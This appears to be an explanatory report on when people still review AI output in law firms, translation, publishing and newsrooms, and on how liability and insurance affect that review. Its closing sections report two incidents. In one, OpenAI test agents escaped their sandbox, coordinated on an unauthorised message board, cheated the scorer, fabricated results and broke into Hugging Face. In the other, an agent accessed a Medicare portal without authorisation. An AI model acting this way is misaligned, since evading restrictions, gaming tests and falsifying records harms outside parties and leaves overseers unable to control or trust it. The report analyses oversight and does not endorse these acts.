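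Some courts have gone much further. One ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to KIOS. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, also made the lawyer pay the opponents who had uncovered the false citations.

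*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented the original. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

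Most of the lawyers in these cases work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50 percent were solo practices and 40 percent had between two and 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but specialist tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis also appeared.

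Large firms make the same mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to AI errors in a court filing in April 2026, and a London court criticised Pinsent Masons in May, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026).

### Why the count is not an error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database because it doesn't show how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many of those contained errors. Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the AI use and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. A citation to a fake case may never appear in the database if nobody notices it, or if a lawyer withdraws it before the judge rules on it.

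The count is also a poor measure of how often lawyers skip the check. If AI invented a case in one brief out of 20, then for every unchecked brief with a fake case, 19 other unchecked briefs would have none. The lawyers who filed those 19 would have broken the same rule but would not appear in the count.

The count also does not show that small firms are more careless. They employ many of the lawyers who appear in court, and Pfefferkorn does not compare their share of the errors with their share of filings. Small firms do, however, have fewer people to check a draft.

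The mix of errors in the record is probably unrepresentative too. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Fifty-three percent were invented citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. An opponent can expose an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to show that a lawyer has misrepresented it. Misrepresented cases may therefore be much more common than the record shows.

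Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but courts take time to rule and he takes time to find their decisions, so the latest figures may rise. Better tools may also have reduced the number of invented cases more than the number of misread ones.

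The share of civil cases in American federal courts brought by plaintiffs without lawyers has also risen, from about 11 percent, where it had stayed for two decades, to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. More filings by people who can't easily check a citation would raise the count even if the AI tools stayed the same.

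### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's main guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, but lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Some courts also require lawyers to label anything they produce with AI. Patrice expects these labels to become useless because AI will soon be part of almost all legal software, so lawyers would have to label everything.

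The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, in August 2026. It tells solicitors that they are accountable for their work however they prepared it, so blaming the AI would not be a defence. Those who supervise junior staff can also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. The SRA cites *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court judgment in which the judges said that a court should probably refer a lawyer to the regulator for putting false citations before it.

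Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes how an immigration tribunal has since extended the warning to people who fail to supervise AI use properly. Law Gazette reports that the SRA received only 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026.

These rules don't require a lawyer to read every document an AI system produces. The SRA lets firms decide how to meet its standards and asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach" to oversight. It is much stricter about court filings, where solicitors must be sure that each case they cite is genuine and relevant. For other work, a firm could argue that checking a sample is enough, though its solicitors would still be responsible for the documents nobody read.

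### Garfield, a law firm built around AI

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm allowed to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield handles an unpaid invoice. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is still within the legal time limit and whether the debtor looks solvent, then drafts a reminder or a formal demand. If the debtor replies, it drafts a response. It can also prepare the court claim, apply for judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, assemble the documents for trial and draft an outline of the argument.

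The client approves each step Garfield takes. Garfield can't propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. This restriction removes the main source of invented citations, and it works only because small debt claims depend mostly on facts and procedure. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

A solicitor also checks each document before it goes out, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. At the time, that solicitor was Philip Young, a co-founder of the firm, who said he would hire more solicitors if Garfield produced more documents than he could check. When the firm launched, however, he had planned to move to checking a risk-based sample once he trusted the results.

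In May 2026 Garfield's client Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, won a contested three-hour trial over £7,000 in unpaid fees. She paid Garfield about £400. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that the AI did all the legal work before the trial, including witness statements and a response to a counterclaim. A human barrister then presented the case.

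Legal Cheek says no lawyer handled the pre-trial work, which is hard to reconcile with Young's account of checking every document. If he was still doing so, Garfield would have taken over the drafting but not replaced human review under the three tests, because a solicitor still read the work, could stop it and was answerable for it.

The firm says it has processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000. That is roughly a dozen claims a week since its authorisation, few enough for one solicitor to keep up with. A more important test of how far lawyers can withdraw is whether the SRA would let them check only a sample of claims at a hundred times that volume.

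### Tests of AI against lawyers

A British television documentary had Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepare a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and would have charged £1,080. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor compared the documents without being told who had drafted which, and chose the trainee's because they contained more information. She called Garfield's a good attempt but thought the judge would have to ask quite a few questions. The test covered a single case, and the supervisor may have recognised her trainee's style.

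Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran larger comparisons. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT scored 80 percent on a set of legal research questions and lawyers scored 71 percent. This suggests that AI can do well on research questions with known answers. It doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's wrong answers a lawyer would have caught, which a firm needs to know before it stops having lawyers check the AI's work. In a February 2025 Vals report, lawyers did better than the AI tools at redlining, or marking up changes to a contract.

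*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested specialist legal research tools on more than 200 questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on 17 percent of questions and Westlaw's on 33 percent, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. These were 2024 products, and newer ones are probably better. Most of the specialist tools' errors would have passed a check that the cited case exists, because the cases were often real.

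*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI as an assistant. Law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a specialist tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on most tasks, with statistically significant productivity gains of 34 to 140 percent. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent AI submitted about as much of it as students without AI. The trial supports giving lawyers these tools, but it didn't test whether an agent could work without a lawyer.

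### Hourly bills and fixed fees

Whether a firm gains from saving a lawyer's time depends on how it charges. Suppose a lawyer costs the firm $100 an hour, and the firm bills clients $300 an hour. An agent drafts a document and the lawyer spends two hours checking it. The check earns the firm $400 if the client pays by the hour, but costs it $200 if the client pays a fixed fee.

A firm that bills by the hour therefore has little reason to shorten the check, and may not want the agent either. Under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for the time they spend checking an AI draft, but not for the time the AI saved them. If the agent replaced eight hours of drafting with 48 minutes, the firm would lose $1,440 of profit on the job.

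The incentive is weaker if the firm has more work than its lawyers can handle, because they could spend the two hours on billable work for another client. Clients can also refuse to pay for so much checking, or move to a cheaper firm.

A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps whatever time it saves, which encourages it to use agents, but also to skip checks whose benefit it can't see. At its launch, Garfield charged £7.50 for a formal demand, which would buy two minutes of checking at the trainee's rate of £225 an hour. A solicitor's time costs the firm less than that rate, but Young still has a strong reason to want a sampling system.

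Lawyers who take a share of the winnings have a similar incentive, because they aren't paid for extra hours. Many American plaintiffs' lawyers work this way. Pfefferkorn found that plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for 56 percent of the cases she studied, and defendants' lawyers for 31 percent. Fees may explain the difference, but so may firm size, because plaintiffs' lawyers also tend to work in smaller firms.

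### More AI tools, but little sign of fewer lawyers

Law firms are spending heavily on AI. Legal Cheek reports that Kirkland & Ellis, a large American firm, has set aside $500 million to build its own tools. Such spending shows that firms expect to use AI, but not that they expect to employ fewer lawyers. One British firm's policy, quoted in Law Gazette, requires anyone who uses AI to say so, check the output and be able to provide the sources, so each AI draft still takes somebody's time.

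There is little evidence on how agents affect the hiring of lawyers. The National Association for Law Placement, which tracks American law graduates, found a record employment rate of more than 93 percent for the class of 2024, but firms had hired most of those graduates before agents were widely used. Young says law firms were interested in Garfield because they could handle more small debt claims without recruiting. That would reduce future hiring without any current lawyer losing a job, though Young was describing the appeal of his own product.

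Some of this work also wasn't being done by lawyers before. Young got the idea for Garfield from his brother-in-law, a plumber, who usually wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them through the courts cost too much. When a claim like that goes ahead, the other side may hire lawyers it wouldn't otherwise have needed. Taquidir's opponent had both a solicitor and a barrister.

People who represent themselves have gone furthest in doing without lawyers, because no professional has to check or sign what they file. They bear the consequences themselves, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counts at least 24 in the United States who have had to pay sanctions over their use of AI. It also reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without authorisation, alleging that its tool convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen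 a disability settlement.

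## Writers, editors and translators

A company needs no licence to publish a text, and nobody has to sign for it as a lawyer signs a court filing. Mistakes also usually cost little. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to write product descriptions, and each published error costs the shop $20 in returns and complaints. An editor's check costs $5 per description and catches 60 percent of errors. By the break-even rule, the check pays for itself only when more than about 42 percent of the descriptions contain an error.

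The answer would be very different for the leaflet in a medicine box or a news story that accuses somebody of fraud. So how far people have withdrawn varies a lot across web and marketing copy, translation, journalism and books.

### Web pages and marketing copy

An article by a human writer can cost a company hundreds of dollars, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three AI-text detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share of articles that were mostly AI-written was 49.6 percent for those published in early 2025 and 49.9 percent a year later. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) treats this plateau as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened yet.

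Graphite suspects the growth stopped because publishers found that AI-written articles do badly in search. In a separate study, it found that these articles mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Articles that nobody finds can't do much harm or earn much money, so only a limited number are worth producing, even when each costs almost nothing.

Other studies have looked beyond articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English-language pages of any age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did the same for pages in every language.

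| Study | What it counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | 50% | Early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% | Mid-2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, written or substantially edited by AI | 35% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, written or substantially edited by AI | 10% | July 2026 |
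| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, written or edited by AI | 24% | August 2026 |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages, since a page from 2012 can't contain ChatGPT's writing. Age doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows, which is even wider for English-only pages. Visokay and colleagues put the share for those pages at 33 percent, more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams sampled Common Crawl and relied mainly on the same detector, Open Pangram.

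Detector error explains some of the gap. Let θ be the true share of AI pages, s the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = θs + (1 − θ)f, so θ = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, so its false positive rate, f, is about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English texts. With those values, Pew's 10 percent becomes about 13 percent, still far below 33 percent.

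The rest probably comes from how the two teams prepared the pages and set the detector. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their version of the detector also flagged pages more readily, including 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. They used a statistical model to correct for this. On pages that mix English with another language, the false-positive rate was 28.5 percent, so those estimates depend heavily on the correction. For English pages, a cautious estimate is that between a tenth and a third contain AI text.

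The studies' findings are more consistent on where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5 percent of .com pages contain it, compared with about 6 percent of pages on American government and university domains. About four-fifths of the growth came from the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. This may be because organisations with more to lose are slower to publish AI text, or just because they keep more old pages online.

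None of these figures measures how much text goes out unread, and the share of web copy that nobody checks is unknown. "AI-edited" includes pages that a person wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish, and a careful editor may have reviewed a fully AI-written page.

Detectors are also much less reliable for judging a single writer than for estimating what share of texts are AI-generated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test of seven older detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-generated, a figure that fell to 11.6 percent after an AI system revised the essays. Current detectors had average error rates below 2 percent in Graphite's tests, but Graphite didn't test them on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

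### Translators who correct machines

Translators have been moving from producing text to checking it for longer than any other profession. In post-editing, software translates a document and a translator corrects the result. The translator usually sees each original sentence beside the machine's version, which they can accept, correct or replace. In light post-editing, the translator fixes only what would mislead a reader, while full post-editing should produce text that reads as well as a human translation.

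Correcting machine translations, known as post-editing, can be much faster than translating from scratch. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2010), Plitt and Masselot timed twelve translators working on texts from the software company Autodesk. The translators completed 74 percent more words in the same time when post-editing. The time savings today are probably larger, since Merali's experiment found that translators worked faster with better models.

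Whether translators gain from this depends on the rate they get. Clients often pay by the word, with a lower rate for post-editing. A translator who works 74 percent faster earns the same per hour as before if the rate falls by 43 percent, and 13 percent less if the client halves it. Good data on rates are scarce. For *The State of Machine Translation Post-Editing (MTPE) in 2025*, the agency GTS Translation sent 3,300 freelancers a survey that covered pricing among other matters, but only 212 answered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

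Translators took up machine translation gradually. In 2022, about 70 percent of independent translators used it, half of them only occasionally, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites surveys of the European language industry suggesting that the share of translation businesses using it grew from over 30 percent in 2023 to over 50 percent in 2025. A different survey found 39 percent in 2014, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

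Most professionals still edit machine output. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 90 to 98 percent of respondents who used machine translation or language models did at least some post-editing, and that customers often returned to human translators after AI-only translation failed. These findings are strong evidence that people remain in the professional market, but they exclude customers who have left it. For example, a hotel that translates its website with a free program and publishes the result has no reason to answer a survey of the language industry.

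Nobody has a reliable count of how much translation is published this way. Google said in 2016 that it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. If a post-editor can correct 5,000 words a day, checking 100 billion would take 20 million post-editors. Most of this translation was probably for private reading, so it didn't replace translators' work. Still, people evidently accept unedited translation when they only need the gist.

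Translators are frustrated with clients who use AI indiscriminately to cut costs, according to a discussion of the 2025 European survey by ELIA, an association of language companies.

### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Online freelance marketplaces quickly show whether clients still hire people, because jobs there are short and the platform records each one. Most studies of these marketplaces use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group's work after ChatGPT's release with the change in the work of a group whose work ChatGPT couldn't do.

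Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared translators with construction designers, using 2,276 freelancers matched on their earlier records. They measured earnings in logarithms, where

effect = (translators after − translators before) − (designers after − designers before)

The result was −0.353, meaning translators' earnings from translation jobs fell by 1 − e^(−0.353), or 29.7 percent, relative to designers' earnings from design jobs. The method assumes that the two groups' earnings would otherwise have changed in parallel. A building boom in the same months would raise designers' earnings and make the translators' loss look larger than it was.

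Studies of wider groups also found losses, though of very different sizes. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations on the marketplace Upwork got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21 percent relative to those for manual-intensive work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell in the parts of a marketplace most exposed to language models.

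*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that in writing and translation, the number of jobs fell faster than the number of active freelancers, so more people competed for each job. It also reports signs of adaptation, with employers asking for more complex work.

These estimates mostly cover the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when clients had chatbots but not agents, so they are a poor guide to demand in 2026. They also don't show that human review disappeared. A shop owner who used to pay for a product description and now asks ChatGPT for one has replaced the writer, but is now the only person who might read it before customers do.

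### How newsrooms check AI text

Newspapers have more to lose from a mistake than most websites do, yet many publish AI text without telling readers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 and classified 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). The team included staff of Pangram, which makes the detector. An outside test of the detector found a false-positive rate of 0.08 percent. At that rate, fewer than 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false positives.

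The share was 1.7 percent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of 200 newspapers they checked, 186 had no public policy on AI use. They also report that 41 percent of the articles labelled AI-generated contained invented claims, which were 8.2 times as likely there as in human-written news. Many of these articles clearly weren't checked effectively. But small papers with few editors may also make more mistakes in articles that people write, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

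Nearly all the large newsrooms that publish their AI rules keep a person in the loop. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares three of them. Reuters uses AI to speed up financial news, but journalists verify the text before publication. The BBC requires human review and labels for AI content, and The Guardian restricts AI to supporting tasks such as transcription. The comparison relies on public documents, so it doesn't show how well journalists follow the rules.

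*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a system used at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. One model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

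At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, reporters write their own stories and AI writes a short version of each. An editor there estimates that a reporter needs a few seconds to two minutes to check the short version, and would need three to five minutes to write one. About one in ten needs a fix. A second editor's check adds a minute or two, which could use up most of the time saved unless that editor would also have read a short version written by the reporter.

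These are one editor's guesses, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner help fund his research centre. But his explanation is plausible. A reporter who has just written the story already knows what a correct summary would contain, while office workers who check a colleague's AI-written report have to find that out first. In a survey he cites, office workers spent nearly 40 percent of the time AI had saved them on rework.

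The Plain Dealer in Cleveland lets AI draft whole articles from reporters' notes. The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* reports that staff review each draft, and that the editor, Chris Quinn, thinks removing writing from reporters' jobs gives them an extra day a week. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, but much of that decline came before language models. Quinn says AI is helping the paper keep the staff it has.

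McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and other regional papers, uses AI to repackage published stories and keeps the original reporter's name on the new versions. According to Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles*, unions have filed grievances and some journalists have reportedly withheld their bylines. A reporter could have to answer for an error in a text they didn't write or read.

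### The summer reading list of May 2025

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Only five existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The other ten were invented titles attributed to real authors.

Fortune (2025) reports that Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer, used AI for his research and didn't check the output. King Features, the Hearst company that sold the supplement, said he hadn't told it about the AI. But an editor could have found the problem without knowing that, by searching for any of the ten nonexistent books in the supplement.

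The Sun-Times didn't read the supplement. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim, an executive at the newspaper's owner, says it had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. If three independent checkers had each caught 60 percent of such errors, only about 6 percent would have reached readers. But each party relied on somebody earlier in the chain, so there may have been no check at all.

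The gap in review existed before the writer used AI. It had probably done little damage until then, because a writer who compiles a list by hand is unlikely to invent ten books by accident. The companies did not change their agreement when the writer's way of working changed. King Features fired Buscaglia, and the Sun-Times' owner said it would require its own editors to review such material.

Some deceptions can't be detected by reading the text alone. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists examples. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist, and became suspicious only when the invoice had a different name on it. The New York Times printed a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI summary of his views. An editor would have had to check the original speech or interview to notice.

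### Books and the value of a named author

An author can publish a book without an editor. Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service has required authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text. It also limits them to three new titles a day, which still allows more than a thousand books a year. Traditional publishers pay for editing and promotion and have a reputation to protect, so they have much less reason to release a book nobody has read.

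Readers of fiction and opinion also tend to care who wrote the text. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial AI detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Detector evidence can't settle such a dispute, so buyers who want human authors may not be able to identify them.

American opinion editors mostly want people to write their own columns. After the financier Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI for an article in The Wall Street Journal, the journalism site Nieman Lab asked 24 newspapers about their policies. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written piece. Such a policy is harder to enforce. Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in 4.5 percent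 of opinion articles and 0.7 percent of news articles at three leading newspapers, including the Journal. Many of the flagged pieces carried the names of senators, chief executives and other prominent guests.

Some outlets have withdrawn AI-assisted work. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT to edit them. In August 2025, Business Insider removed two essays submitted by an apparently fictitious freelancer. But TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that a few months later Business Insider began a trial of AI-written news, with human editors and an "AI News Desk" byline. Business Insider seems to have objected more to the deception than to the AI.

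Surveys suggest that readers would penalise AI text if they knew about it. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 56 percent of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew an AI system had written it. But people may still read such articles. The Plain Dealer openly uses AI to write stories based on its podcasts, and Quinn says these drew more than 10 million page views in a year. Page views don't measure trust, and some of those readers may have missed the label. Most newspapers don't label AI-written articles, so readers who want to avoid them have no practical way to do so.

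## Failures, liability and law that keep people in the process

A publisher can often do without an editor because much of the harm from a mistake falls on readers or the people it writes about. If the publisher has to pay for that harm, human review can become worth the money even though the agent is as reliable as before.

### Who pays for a wrong tax return

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to prepare tax returns. Two percent of the returns contain a serious mistake. Each mistake costs the client a $6,000 penalty, and the firm refunds its $500 fee. An accountant could check each return for $60 and would catch 60 percent of the mistakes, so checking would prevent a mistake in 1.2 percent of returns.

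| Situation | Firm's average loss per mistake | Saving from a check, per return | Is a $60 check worth it to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client pays the penalty | $500 | $6 | No |
| The firm has to pay the penalty | $6,500 | $78 | Yes |
| The firm has to pay, but only half the clients claim | $3,500 | $42 | No |
| The firm has to pay, but usually corrects the return in time, for $1,000 on average | $1,500 | $18 | No |
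| An insurer pays the penalty, for a fixed premium | $500 | $6 | No |

Liability makes this firm keep the human check only if clients recover at least three-quarters of their losses. Liability matters less when mistakes are easy to reverse, as they often are in software.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the ruling gives airlines little reason to check every answer. If one answer in 100 caused a loss of that size, a reviewer caught 60 percent of these errors, and one in ten affected customers claimed, checking would save the airline about 49 cents per answer. That pays for about a minute of work at C$30 an hour.

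### What insurers will cover

In the tax example, insurance shifts the financial reason for checking returns from the firm to the insurer. The insurer expects to pay $120 per return without review and $48 with it. The firm would keep the accountant for a discount of $54 per return, and the insurer could afford up to $72. They can make this deal only if the insurer can verify that the firm checks the returns and can estimate how many mistakes the checks prevent. Insurers have few past claims involving agents to learn from.

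Some insurers would rather not cover AI risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he was more worried that a single AI provider's mistake could cause thousands of losses at once.

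If an insurance policy excludes the $6,500 loss, the accounting firm has to bear it, so human review pays for itself again, unless the firm is too small to pay many such claims anyway.

Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, audits agents against its own standard before insuring them. Such cover could let firms drop routine review if the audits are good enough, although somebody would still have to check the agents occasionally.

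### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a company test in July 2026, many agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public models have. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

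Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would otherwise reject their answers. OpenAI says this extra work did not improve their scores.

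People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| 8 July | The agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
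| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

An alert at OpenAI started the investigation eight days after the break-in. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

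More people reading the agents' output might not have prevented this, because somebody had already noticed the message board in May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. People could still stop the agents, so OpenAI passed that part of the stopping test, but this was of little use until the right people knew about the problem.

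The agents also made decisions faster than people could have reviewed them. One agent recognised that its next action went beyond its task and paused, which in effect escalated the decision to another agent with the same bad goal. That agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

A reviewer also could not have relied on the agents' records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false results that agents had produced deliberately. The false results that investigators saw were tests of the trick and easy to spot, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, a firm that audits agents needs records the agents can't alter.

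The incident is weaker evidence about agents that write reports or contracts. OpenAI had told these agents to break into software, and they broke into the wrong target. Many of them also had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An internal research model did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

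Commercial products also have more safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's production safeguards would have identified the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not examine that question, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim.

### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a government system during a task much closer to office work. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the information and took unauthorised steps to reach it. It obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance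 system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw individual patients' records.

A person who reviewed only the finished research would probably have seen a plausible figure for spending on skin medicines. They would have discovered the break-in only by checking how the agent got that figure. The case shows that an agent can seriously overstep its authority on a task unrelated to computer security, but not how often commercial agents do so, because this one lacked the usual safeguards of a public product.

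Disclosure was slow at almost every stage. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, the breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

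Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand the facts. Its account did change, as the September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials and OpenAI later said that it had. But the agency couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about, and Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as calling the company's response "not good enough".

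Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Public knowledge of such incidents therefore depends heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose, and they don't always volunteer it. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it.

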